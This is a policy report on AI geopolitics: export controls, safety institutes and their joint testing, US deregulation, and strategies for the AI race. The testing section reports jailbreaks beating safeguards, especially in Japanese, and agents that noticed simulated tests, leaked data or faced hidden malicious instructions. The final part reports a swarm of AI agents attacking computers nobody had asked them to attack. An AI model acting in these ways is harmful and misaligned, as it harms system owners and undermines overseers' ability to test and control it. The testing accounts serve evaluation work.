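Many purchases were legal. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, because they feared new controls. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose January 2025 model startled American investors, trained its models on American chips that were legal to sell because the restrictions came late, according to the Institute for Progress.

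Smugglers also supplied chips to China. CNAS later estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because analysts have to extrapolate from the cases that come to light. Legal sales may have mattered as much. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell more than a million H20s in China in 2024. A million H20s have a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion, while 140,000 smuggled chips would total about 2.2 billion even if every one were an H100.

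Huawei also obtained chips from TSMC through intermediaries. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese firms received a million or more advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, in this way or through legal orders. The foreign direct product rule failed to stop the sales through intermediaries because it depends on what the factory knows, and CSIS explains that factories had trouble detecting customers who misdescribed their designs. A companion rule of January 2025 therefore required factories to collect evidence from approved chip designers or packaging companies before exporting advanced chips without a licence.

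Finally, Chinese companies rented chips in foreign data centres, and no reliable total exists for that.

Despite these leaks, China had far less compute than the United States. The research group Epoch AI compiled public information on about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated in early 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, and Chinese owners had good reason to keep their machines secret. The gap also doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because American companies were spending heavily on data centres and would have led anyway.

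### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to close gaps in its export controls by regulating the global trade in AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025 and usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 allies that could buy chips almost freely, including Britain, Japan and France. About 120 countries in the middle tier faced caps on their purchases, and the bottom tier, which included China and Russia, remained barred.

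Each middle-tier country could import chips equivalent to about 50,000 H100s under ordinary licences. On the assumptions used earlier, that is enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap. A buyer with only that many would need nearly five years for the same run.

Companies could exceed the cap if they met security conditions. A company from the United States or a close ally could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in many countries if it kept at least three-quarters of its AI compute in top-tier countries and no more than seven per cent in any one middle-tier country. Companies based in the middle tier could apply for authorisation at specific sites, but had to protect the chips and any stored models against theft and reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers. A middle-tier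 government could double its country's cap by agreeing to security arrangements with Washington.

The rule was the first to control model weights as well as chips. It applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with at least 10^26 operations. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less capable than the best open ones. These exemptions were sensible, since licensing cannot restrict capabilities that anyone can get by downloading an open model, but they meant that more closed models would become exempt as the best open models improved.

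Supporters saw this as a fair bargain. Countries would get large amounts of American compute if they kept the chips out of China and protected the models from theft. Anthropic backed the rule but asked for a lower limit on small orders, because smugglers could combine them. CSIS judged that the two January rules closed most of the known loopholes, but doubted that the bureau could enforce them. The bureau would have relied heavily on buyers to report how many chips they already had. If several companies competed for the last part of a country's cap, it would have had no clear way to choose between them.

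Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness by controlling technology already in ordinary computers. Microsoft later warned that customers in middle-tier countries would conclude they could not rely on American suppliers and turn to China. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle tier, including Poland, a NATO ally. Two European commissioners responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Their complaint reflected a weakness in the rule's design, which based the caps first on a country's place in an American ranking and only then on how well its data centres protected chips and models.

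Companies had until May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), expected the concerns behind the rule to matter to the incoming Trump administration too. But the bureau told its officers not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. So nobody learned whether middle-tier countries would have accepted stricter security in return for more chips.

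## Early summits, safety institutes and shared testing, from 2023

In November 2023, soon after the second round of chip controls, China and the United States both signed a statement on AI risk at a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* states that developers of unusually powerful AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. It encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, but did not require testing.

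On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China, which had joined the general statement about risk, is not on the list and is still outside the group that planned to examine models together.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made more specific promises. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for assessing its models, with thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody else had the power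 to enforce them. Ten countries and the European Union also signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which led to the international network of institutes.

### Promises in place of rules

Both summits relied on a bargain in which governments would build up their own testing expertise and companies would let them examine new models, but no law would make a company wait for the result. This suited governments that wanted to act on frontier risk without slowing their own industries, and it was quick to set up. Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes in November 2023, and the following April they agreed to develop a common approach to testing, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. and U.K. to Collaborate on AI Safety Testing Frameworks* (2024).

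Companies had several reasons to agree. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private companies lack. They can also find faults before customers or criminals do, and a company that cooperates has a better argument against compulsory testing. In *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, Atlantic Council fellows Fuelle and Lang (2025) argue that tests everyone trusts should also help AI to spread, because businesses want certainty about what they are buying.

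A company is most likely to abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it would be expensive. It may accept a two-week test that fits its release schedule but refuse to hold back a finished model while a rival sells a similar one. By November 2024, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) had reported signs that Britain was moving away from requiring developers to submit their models, and had noted doubts about the future of the American institute.

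### How an institute tests a model

An institute can test any model already on the market, but it needs the developer's permission to test one before release. Britain's institute tested models already on the market in April 2024, covering cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, according to UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). OpenAI gave the American and British institutes limited-time access to its o1 model before releasing it on 5 December 2024. The institutes ran separate but complementary tests and shared their findings with OpenAI before the release, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute.

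Once they have access, the testers decide exactly what to measure. They have to turn a general worry, for example that a model could help hackers, into a task they can score, such as breaking into a practice computer and retrieving a hidden file. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint guide from the institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises against using tests on which every leading model scores near the top or whose questions may have been in the training data.

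The next step is elicitation, or trying to get the model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail because it misunderstood the instructions or refused to follow them, and a tester who stops there will underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve. Testers therefore reword the prompts, try again and record each change. The guide advises scoring every model the same way but not necessarily using the same prompts, because wording that suits one model may handicap another.

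Another language model often grades the answers, since there can be thousands. Human reviewers should check a sample of its grades, and testers should read some transcripts to make sure that failures came from the model being tested and not from the testing software.

The last step is a report. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian institute explains why a single score can mislead. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. The institute wants testers to publish their purpose, methods, model settings, uncertainties and conflicts of interest. But it wants them to withhold weapons-related questions and successful methods of attack, along with a large part of each test set so that developers cannot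 train on it. Testers could share more of this material with the developer or trusted governments.

### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which served as the first chair. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists their priorities as safety research, best practice in testing, common approaches to interpreting test results, and including more countries. The members also hoped to avoid duplicating one another's work.

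NIST did not explain in its announcement why China was left out, but several reasons seem likely. China had not signed the Seoul statement of intent, and it had no single state institute comparable to the British or American one. Testing whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or weapons also reveals which threats a government fears and how well it can detect them, and the United States would probably not want to show that to a military rival. At the San Francisco meeting, the US government also launched a taskforce on national security testing, partly to stop adversaries from misusing American innovation.

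China has since backed an organisation of its own. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Nemko Digital's *29 Nations Sign Pact Establishing Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026).

### The joint testing exercises

The network has published three joint exercises, mainly to find out whether its members could test models in the same way.

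| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two models on leaks and fraud, two on cybersecurity, all unnamed |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Harmful requests, attacks on safeguards, cybersecurity | Agents handling private data, fraud and cybersecurity |
| Languages | 14, in the knowledge test | Ten | Nine, in the leak and fraud tests |
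| Members | The US, Britain and Singapore ran the tests; others advised | All ten, with the US helping only on cybersecurity | All except the US |

The first exercise used easy public tests, but the three institutes still got different results. On a school mathematics test, Singapore initially reported that the model answered 89.9 per cent of questions correctly, while the United States reported 96.4 per cent, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The institutes compared their code and found differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score for the same model was 96.2 per cent, which lowered its estimate of the error rate from about ten per cent to four.

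The gap in the reading test came from deliberate choices. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and gave it detailed instructions, and it scored 82.7. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. If a law had set a danger threshold at 80, the same model would have exceeded it only in the American test.

In the second exercise, the members checked whether safeguards held up when people made harmful requests in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English. Their safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. In Japan's tests, jailbreaks on one model succeeded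 64 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26 per cent in English.

The automated grader also missed many harmful answers. Reviewers read 400 Japanese answers from each model and judged 111 of the 800 unacceptable. The grader caught 52 of these and passed the other 59. One common cause, across languages, was an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The reviewers could see the grader's verdicts, so they may have agreed with it more often than they would have independently.

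National law also complicated the comparison. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that T.S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the cybersecurity tests ran more smoothly and took less time later because the members agreed on prompts and software at the start.

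The third exercise covered AI agents. Testers gave each agent simulated tools and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but could expose the agent to a hidden malicious instruction or a password it should not pass on. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. These figures reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could also fail by not completing an innocent task, which happened in about 30 per cent of such tasks in English. A few agents appeared to notice that the situation was simulated, so they might have behaved differently with real money or data.

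Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests with various settings. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, and ten attempts at each task gave little more certainty than five. These findings could save small institutes money. But a single attempt was not enough, because one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier of two task sets on some attempts and failed them on others. The choice of task set affected scores more than any of the settings did, so governments that want comparable results need to agree on the tasks first.

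The first two exercises tested models that anyone could download, so no company had to trust ten governments with an unreleased product. The joint American and British tests before release required companies to place that trust in only two governments, which were close allies.

### A new name and purpose

The July 2025 exercise appears to be the latest that the whole network has published. Some members have also worked in smaller groups. South Korea and Singapore tested whether AI agents leak data during routine office work and found that the agents sometimes did, even when nobody was trying to make them (Werner, 2026, *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*).

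In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and agreed to change the network's mandate and name, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year. The new mandate is to improve the science of measuring AI, which governments can support whether they worry more about catastrophe or slow adoption.

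The members still describe the network's purpose differently. Britain's institute emphasises trust and adoption. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the United States says it takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim makes Washington unlikely to welcome China as a member.

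Britain became the network's coordinator for 2026. In February the members published eight points of agreement, including that testers should state their objectives, make their work reproducible and consider different languages. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the members left open what information testers should share. In July the network met in Seoul and published its first best-practice guide. The network still had its ten original members and planned to give particular attention to agents in further guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

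The guide covers only tests that software can grade automatically. It leaves out deliberate attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and experiments on whether a model helps people do things they could not otherwise do. The members have so far agreed on the easier tests, but a government that fears cyberattacks or biological weapons would most need the harder ones.

### Accepting one another's results

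Under mutual recognition, a government would accept the results of another country's institute instead of repeating the test. The network has not adopted such a scheme, though its founding aims of reducing duplication and interpreting tests in a common way point towards one. Fuelle and Lang similarly urge governments to encourage globally recognised tests.

Chemical regulation provides a precedent. Since 1981, members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed methods. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical. Under a similar AI agreement, one institute could measure how well a model carries out cyberattacks, and each government would decide how to respond.

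The benefit of a shared test depends on how the institutes would otherwise work. If ten institutes tested a model one after another, for two weeks each, the developer would wait 20 weeks. At the current pace, METR's time horizon for the best models would more than double in that time. If all ten worked at once, the wait would be two weeks, but ten teams would need access to the unreleased model, and any of them might leak something. One trusted test would avoid both the long delay and the wider exposure.

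But duplication also catches mistakes. Singapore's first mathematics score was wrong, and the error was found because two other institutes had run the same test. A sensible scheme would keep some repeat tests, perhaps on a random sample of tasks.

Some results also don't transfer well between countries. A cyberattack works much the same way everywhere, so Japan could reasonably rely on a British test of a model's hacking ability, but not on an English-language test of its safeguards, because attacks on those safeguards worked much better in Japanese.

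Governments might also doubt one another's impartiality, especially when an institute tests companies from its own country. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that when the American institute changed its name in 2025, it gained the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A European regulator could reasonably ask to see the transcripts before accepting that institute's verdict on an American model. To check the verdict properly, the regulator might also need the dangerous questions and attack methods that the Canadian institute would keep from the public. Allies can exchange such material under controls, but a rival could use it to improve its own weapons or attacks.

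Mutual recognition would do little where the law does not require a test. It could matter in the European Union, where the code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for reproducible evaluations of the models it covers. In countries where testing is voluntary, an institute that finds a serious danger can warn the developer but cannot stop the release.

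## The United States puts speed first, 2025

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Biden's order, issued in October 2023, had among other things required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. On 23 January Trump signed his own order, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. It also gave officials 180 days to write a plan, according to USIP, a US institute for peace research.

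### The Paris summit

In February 2025 France hosted the next summit in the series that had begun at Bletchley Park. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He also warned foreign governments that the United States would not accept tighter rules on its technology companies.

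Vance invited other countries to cooperate with the United States, follow its model of light regulation and help keep AI and chips from hostile states. He said governments that bought cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian countries would give those countries a hold over their information networks. President Emmanuel Macron of France also wanted less red tape, but he said that trustworthy AI needed regulation, according to DW.

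China and around 60 other countries signed the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical and safe (RTHK, 2025). The United States and Britain did not sign, although both had signed a statement with China at Bletchley.

The two refusals apparently had opposite motives, as the Law Gazette pointed out. The US government gave no reasons, but Vance's speech suggests that it feared too much regulation. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security, and the minister Twycross (2025) repeated this explanation in a letter that July. Downing Street denied that it was following the American lead. But in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says it is hard to identify anything in the declaration that the British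 government disagreed with. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

### New names for the safety institutes

Three days after the summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and gave up work on bias and freedom of speech, although Kraus notes that in 2023 it had pledged to study bias and misinformation. Its technical work changed only in part, since it had already been testing models for several of the risks Kyle listed.

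In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The American change went further, because CAISI also took on the job of resisting foreign regulation of American technology. The White House later asked it to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. But CAISI kept the job of testing American models for dangerous capabilities.

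### The argument for speed

Supporters of speed believe the leading country sets the world's technical standards. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that to win the race "you need to have the biggest ecosystem", as reported in Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025). Once foreign companies build their products on American chips and models, their engineers learn those tools and switching becomes expensive. If the United States is slow to supply its allies, they may build on Chinese technology instead.

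They also argue that economic and military strength depends on how widely a country uses AI. The White House described slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the main bottleneck, and partly blamed complex regulation. It also wanted the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively. Business groups agreed. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's speech as a needed shift away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The military argument has an older academic basis in the work of the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued in the 1960s that a large imbalance of power favours peace because the weaker side would be foolish to fight.

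Advocates of speed also argue that officials who write rules early have to guess which systems will prove dangerous. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, would miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, favours "permissionless innovation", in which companies can try new things without first seeking approval. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for taking this approach.

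Early rules may also protect large companies from competition. A rule that cost every company $2 million a year would take 20 per cent of a $10 million budget, but only 0.02 per cent of a $10 billion budget. Vance said in Paris that the companies asking for safety regulation were often those already ahead. This described 2025 poorly, because OpenAI and Google were asking Washington that year to override state AI laws.

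Finally, supporters expect China to keep developing AI whatever the United States does. Sacks complained that Biden had issued an order that hamstrung American companies, without asking whether China would restrict its own. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Even Amodei, who now wants a slower pace, told the Senate in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

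Companies have an interest in lighter rules, so their support is weak evidence that the argument is right. Anthropic and OpenAI did, however, want federal agencies to work with developers on security, including by assessing powerful models quickly and sharing classified intelligence about threats.

### The Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which calls for the United States to win the AI race "just like we won the space race" (quoted in Goodwin, 2025). On its opening page, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The detailed recommendations, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), are more varied than this language suggests and amount to an attempt to combine speed, cooperation and security.

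To speed up AI development, the White House told federal agencies to find and remove rules that held AI back. It also wanted faster permits for data centres and more support for open-weight models. To promote cooperation, it proposed selling allies complete packages of American hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Groups of companies would propose the packages, the Commerce Department would choose among them, and other agencies would help arrange sales that met American security requirements. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had instead tried to get security commitments from most countries by capping their chip purchases.

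The White House was stricter about security. It recommended finding ways to check the location of advanced chips and placing new export controls on the components of chipmaking machines. If allies undercut American controls by selling to the same buyers, Washington could threaten them with tariffs. CAISI would work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Federally funded research institutions would have to get synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened both orders and customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on assurances.

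Most of these security measures fall on foreign buyers, equipment makers and biology laboratories, so they hardly slow American AI developers. This sensibly avoids some of the conflict between speed and security. But the two conflict most when a finished American model turns out to be dangerous, and the Action Plan did not propose giving CAISI power to delay a release.

The support for open-weight models is also in tension with the effort to deny AI to rivals, because a Chinese military laboratory can download them too. The White House had good reasons to support them. Businesses can run an open model on their own computers without sending sensitive data to anyone, and researchers can examine it closely. The plan's idea of cooperation was narrow. The White House wanted an alliance of countries that used American technology and followed American export controls, and in international bodies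 it aimed to counter Chinese influence rather than agree on shared precautions with China.

### The campaign against state laws

Congress had passed no general AI law, so states wrote their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. In the Senate, Cruz tried to save the moratorium with a compromise but failed, according to Construction Dive, and senators voted 99 to 1 at the start of July to remove it from the bill.

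OpenAI argued that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation and weaken America's lead. Google wanted a single national framework for frontier models. Some state politicians were sympathetic, including Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed a major AI law in 2024 but supported a federal moratorium. The companies had a fair point about the cost of following dozens of different laws, but the House's moratorium would have blocked state rules without putting any national rules in their place.

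In the Action Plan, the White House proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, while respecting their right to pass "prudent laws". It did not define which rules were burdensome or which laws were prudent. States kept legislating, and in September California passed a law requiring developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which partly addresses the worry that rules crush small companies.

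In December Trump tried again by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the result depended on Congress and the courts.

### How long a lead lasts

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that gaining a month in AI development does more for national security than any reduction in risk through oversight. He argues that this can be true only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down considerably, and the benefits of being first outweigh the dangers of rushing.

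Few officials hold the belief in such a pure form, as the Action Plan's security measures show. Abiri also quotes Vance as saying that only American AI leadership can "safeguard American AI", but in the transcript Vance promises to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse.

Abiri's main evidence that leads vanish comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. These percentages are hard to interpret, because Arena scores work like chess ratings and have no natural zero. Leading models then scored around 1,300, so the lead fell from about 120 points to about 22. With a 120-point lead, the American model would win about 67 per cent of votes against the best Chinese one, and with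 a 22-point lead about 53 per cent.

That is a large change, but the votes measure which answers people prefer, not which model is better at finding software flaws or designing weapons. Abiri also cites MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on which the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. By then the leading models scored near the top of the test, so it could no longer distinguish them well.

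He attributes the narrowing partly to falling costs. The price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, or pieces of text, in two years. His figure of a 280-fold fall is correct. Cheaper computing helps a laggard match last year's best models, but the leader can use the same savings to move further ahead.

Abiri compares DeepSeek's training cost of $6 million with about $100 million for American competitors, though he acknowledges that its total development cost was probably much higher. He also describes DeepSeek's H800 chips as export-restricted, although Nvidia could legally sell them to China until October 2023. DeepSeek is therefore better evidence for the value of efficient engineering than for the failure of export controls.

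When progress is fast, a short lead in time can mean a large lead in capability. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a developer seven months behind has a time horizon only about a quarter as long as the leader's. A government could use those months to find and repair flaws in its power grid before a rival's model could exploit them. Abiri accepts that a year of superiority might justify some risk if it brought benefits of this kind. But these benefits depend on someone testing the model, finding out what it can attack and fixing the weaknesses, and a government in a hurry may skip this work.

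Rapid catching up also creates a problem for Abiri's side. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months, an American rule that keeps a dangerous ability off the market may protect people only for those months, especially if the Chinese developer then publishes its model's weights. Rapid catching up therefore weakens the case for one country regulating alone as well as the case for racing. It strengthens the case for rules that several countries share and for defences that work whoever builds the model. The White House came close to accepting that rivals catch up quickly when it justified CAISI's tests, since it expected the risks in American models to preview what adversaries would have "in the near future".

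### What rules cost

Abiri argues that good rules can speed companies up, but much of his evidence is indirect. As early evidence about AI, he cites a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors saw clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut its approval time for outside data by 58 per cent. The figure is IBM's own, and approving data is very different from testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

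His example from British finance is more useful. The regulator there lets selected companies test new products under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox". Companies that completed the scheme received authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual and attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though this may be partly because the regulator chose promising companies. The Action Plan also recommended sandboxes for AI, so supporters and critics of deregulation agree on at least one kind of rule.

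Abiri also describes how American drug regulators cut their median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after Congress let them charge companies fees and set deadlines. This shows that staff and deadlines can make an existing review much faster, but not that companies move faster with a review than without one. Even a ten-month review would be very long for a frontier model, since METR's time horizon would double nearly three times in that time.

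There is better evidence that broad rules hurt small companies. Abiri himself reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and that 90 per cent of small banks said their compliance costs had risen. Vance's complaint about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, also has support. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) found that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and that the number of new apps fell by half. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that after the law took effect, websites dropped small technology suppliers more often than large ones, which left the market more concentrated.

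However, the GDPR applies to almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data, while a testing rule for frontier models would apply to a few companies that already spend billions of dollars on computing. The delay from testing would matter much more to them than the fee. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, also attributes Europe's weakness in technology less to the GDPR than to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy.

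China's experience supports both sides. Since 2023 its government has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public, so Sacks was wrong to assume that only American companies faced such rules. But Chinese regulators dropped some of the stricter proposals in their first draft, and the assessment still delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Once the paperwork had become standard, applicants often passed within weeks. The delay a rule causes evidently depends a good deal on whether officials are ready to apply it.

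### Why the change is hard to reverse

Other governments also turned towards speed. Kraus points out that France proposed European rules for general-purpose models in 2022 but opposed them in late 2023, a year before Trump's election. Between those two positions, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that the cost of complying could kill the company. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

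In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, an analysis for the Indian think tank Takshashila, Reddy (2026) argues that governments put speed first because they fear their rivals. A government that fears a rival funds its own AI industry. As that industry becomes more capable, the rival grows afraid and does the same, which increases the first government's fear. Fear also makes both governments unwilling to accept binding rules, so agreements become weaker. The fear then remains because nobody trusts these agreements to restrain the other side.

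Reddy thinks the public pressure that should slow this down arrives late and then loses force. People demand regulation once they see harm, but harms take time to become visible, while a growing industry can spend more on lobbying. As capable models spread to thousands of companies, regulators also find it harder to know whom to regulate.

This account fits the events of 2025 fairly well, but it outlines causes without measuring their strength. Reddy also writes that the two most capable states walked away in Paris, but China signed the declaration. Its signature is weak evidence against his argument, since the declaration demanded little, but it shows that a country in the race may still find it useful to appear cooperative. The public pressure did not fail completely either, since American states kept passing AI laws and the Senate protected their right to do so.

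Reddy sees two ways to break the cycle. One is an event alarming enough to bring regulation forward. His example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which led governments to consider oversight before release because it could exploit software flaws on its own. The other is for governments to get better at monitoring AI, so that they can respond before harm is widespread. CAISI and Britain's institute already did some of this work and had continued it after being renamed.

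## Plans to win, deter, share or stop the race, 2024 to 2026

The White House promised in its Action Plan to win the AI race but did not define the finish line, although several American writers had already chosen one. These writers expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as the most capable people, and soon afterwards superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. They disagreed about whether the United States should try to build superintelligence first, threaten to sabotage anyone who came close, build it jointly with other countries, or stop everyone from building it.

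### Winning first

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, made the best-known case for winning the race. He expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would accelerate every branch of science and technology, giving its owner a decisive military advantage. He thought China could still win, and that a Chinese victory might lead to a stable totalitarian world government.

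Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build the necessary data centres at home and raise its electricity production by tens of per cent. In his chapter summaries in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, he complained that American laboratories were practically handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. He called for security that could withstand a foreign intelligence service. He argued that the United States could then use part of its lead to work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

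In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

Amodei proposed a broader version of this strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would require members to share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would also adopt compatible safety rules, help defend one another and renounce the use of AI for repression. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing American Marines from the Second World War. He hopes that the whole world will eventually join the coalition.

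By September Amodei also wanted American companies to slow down, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with an employee's access. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, limited to commitments each side could verify. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

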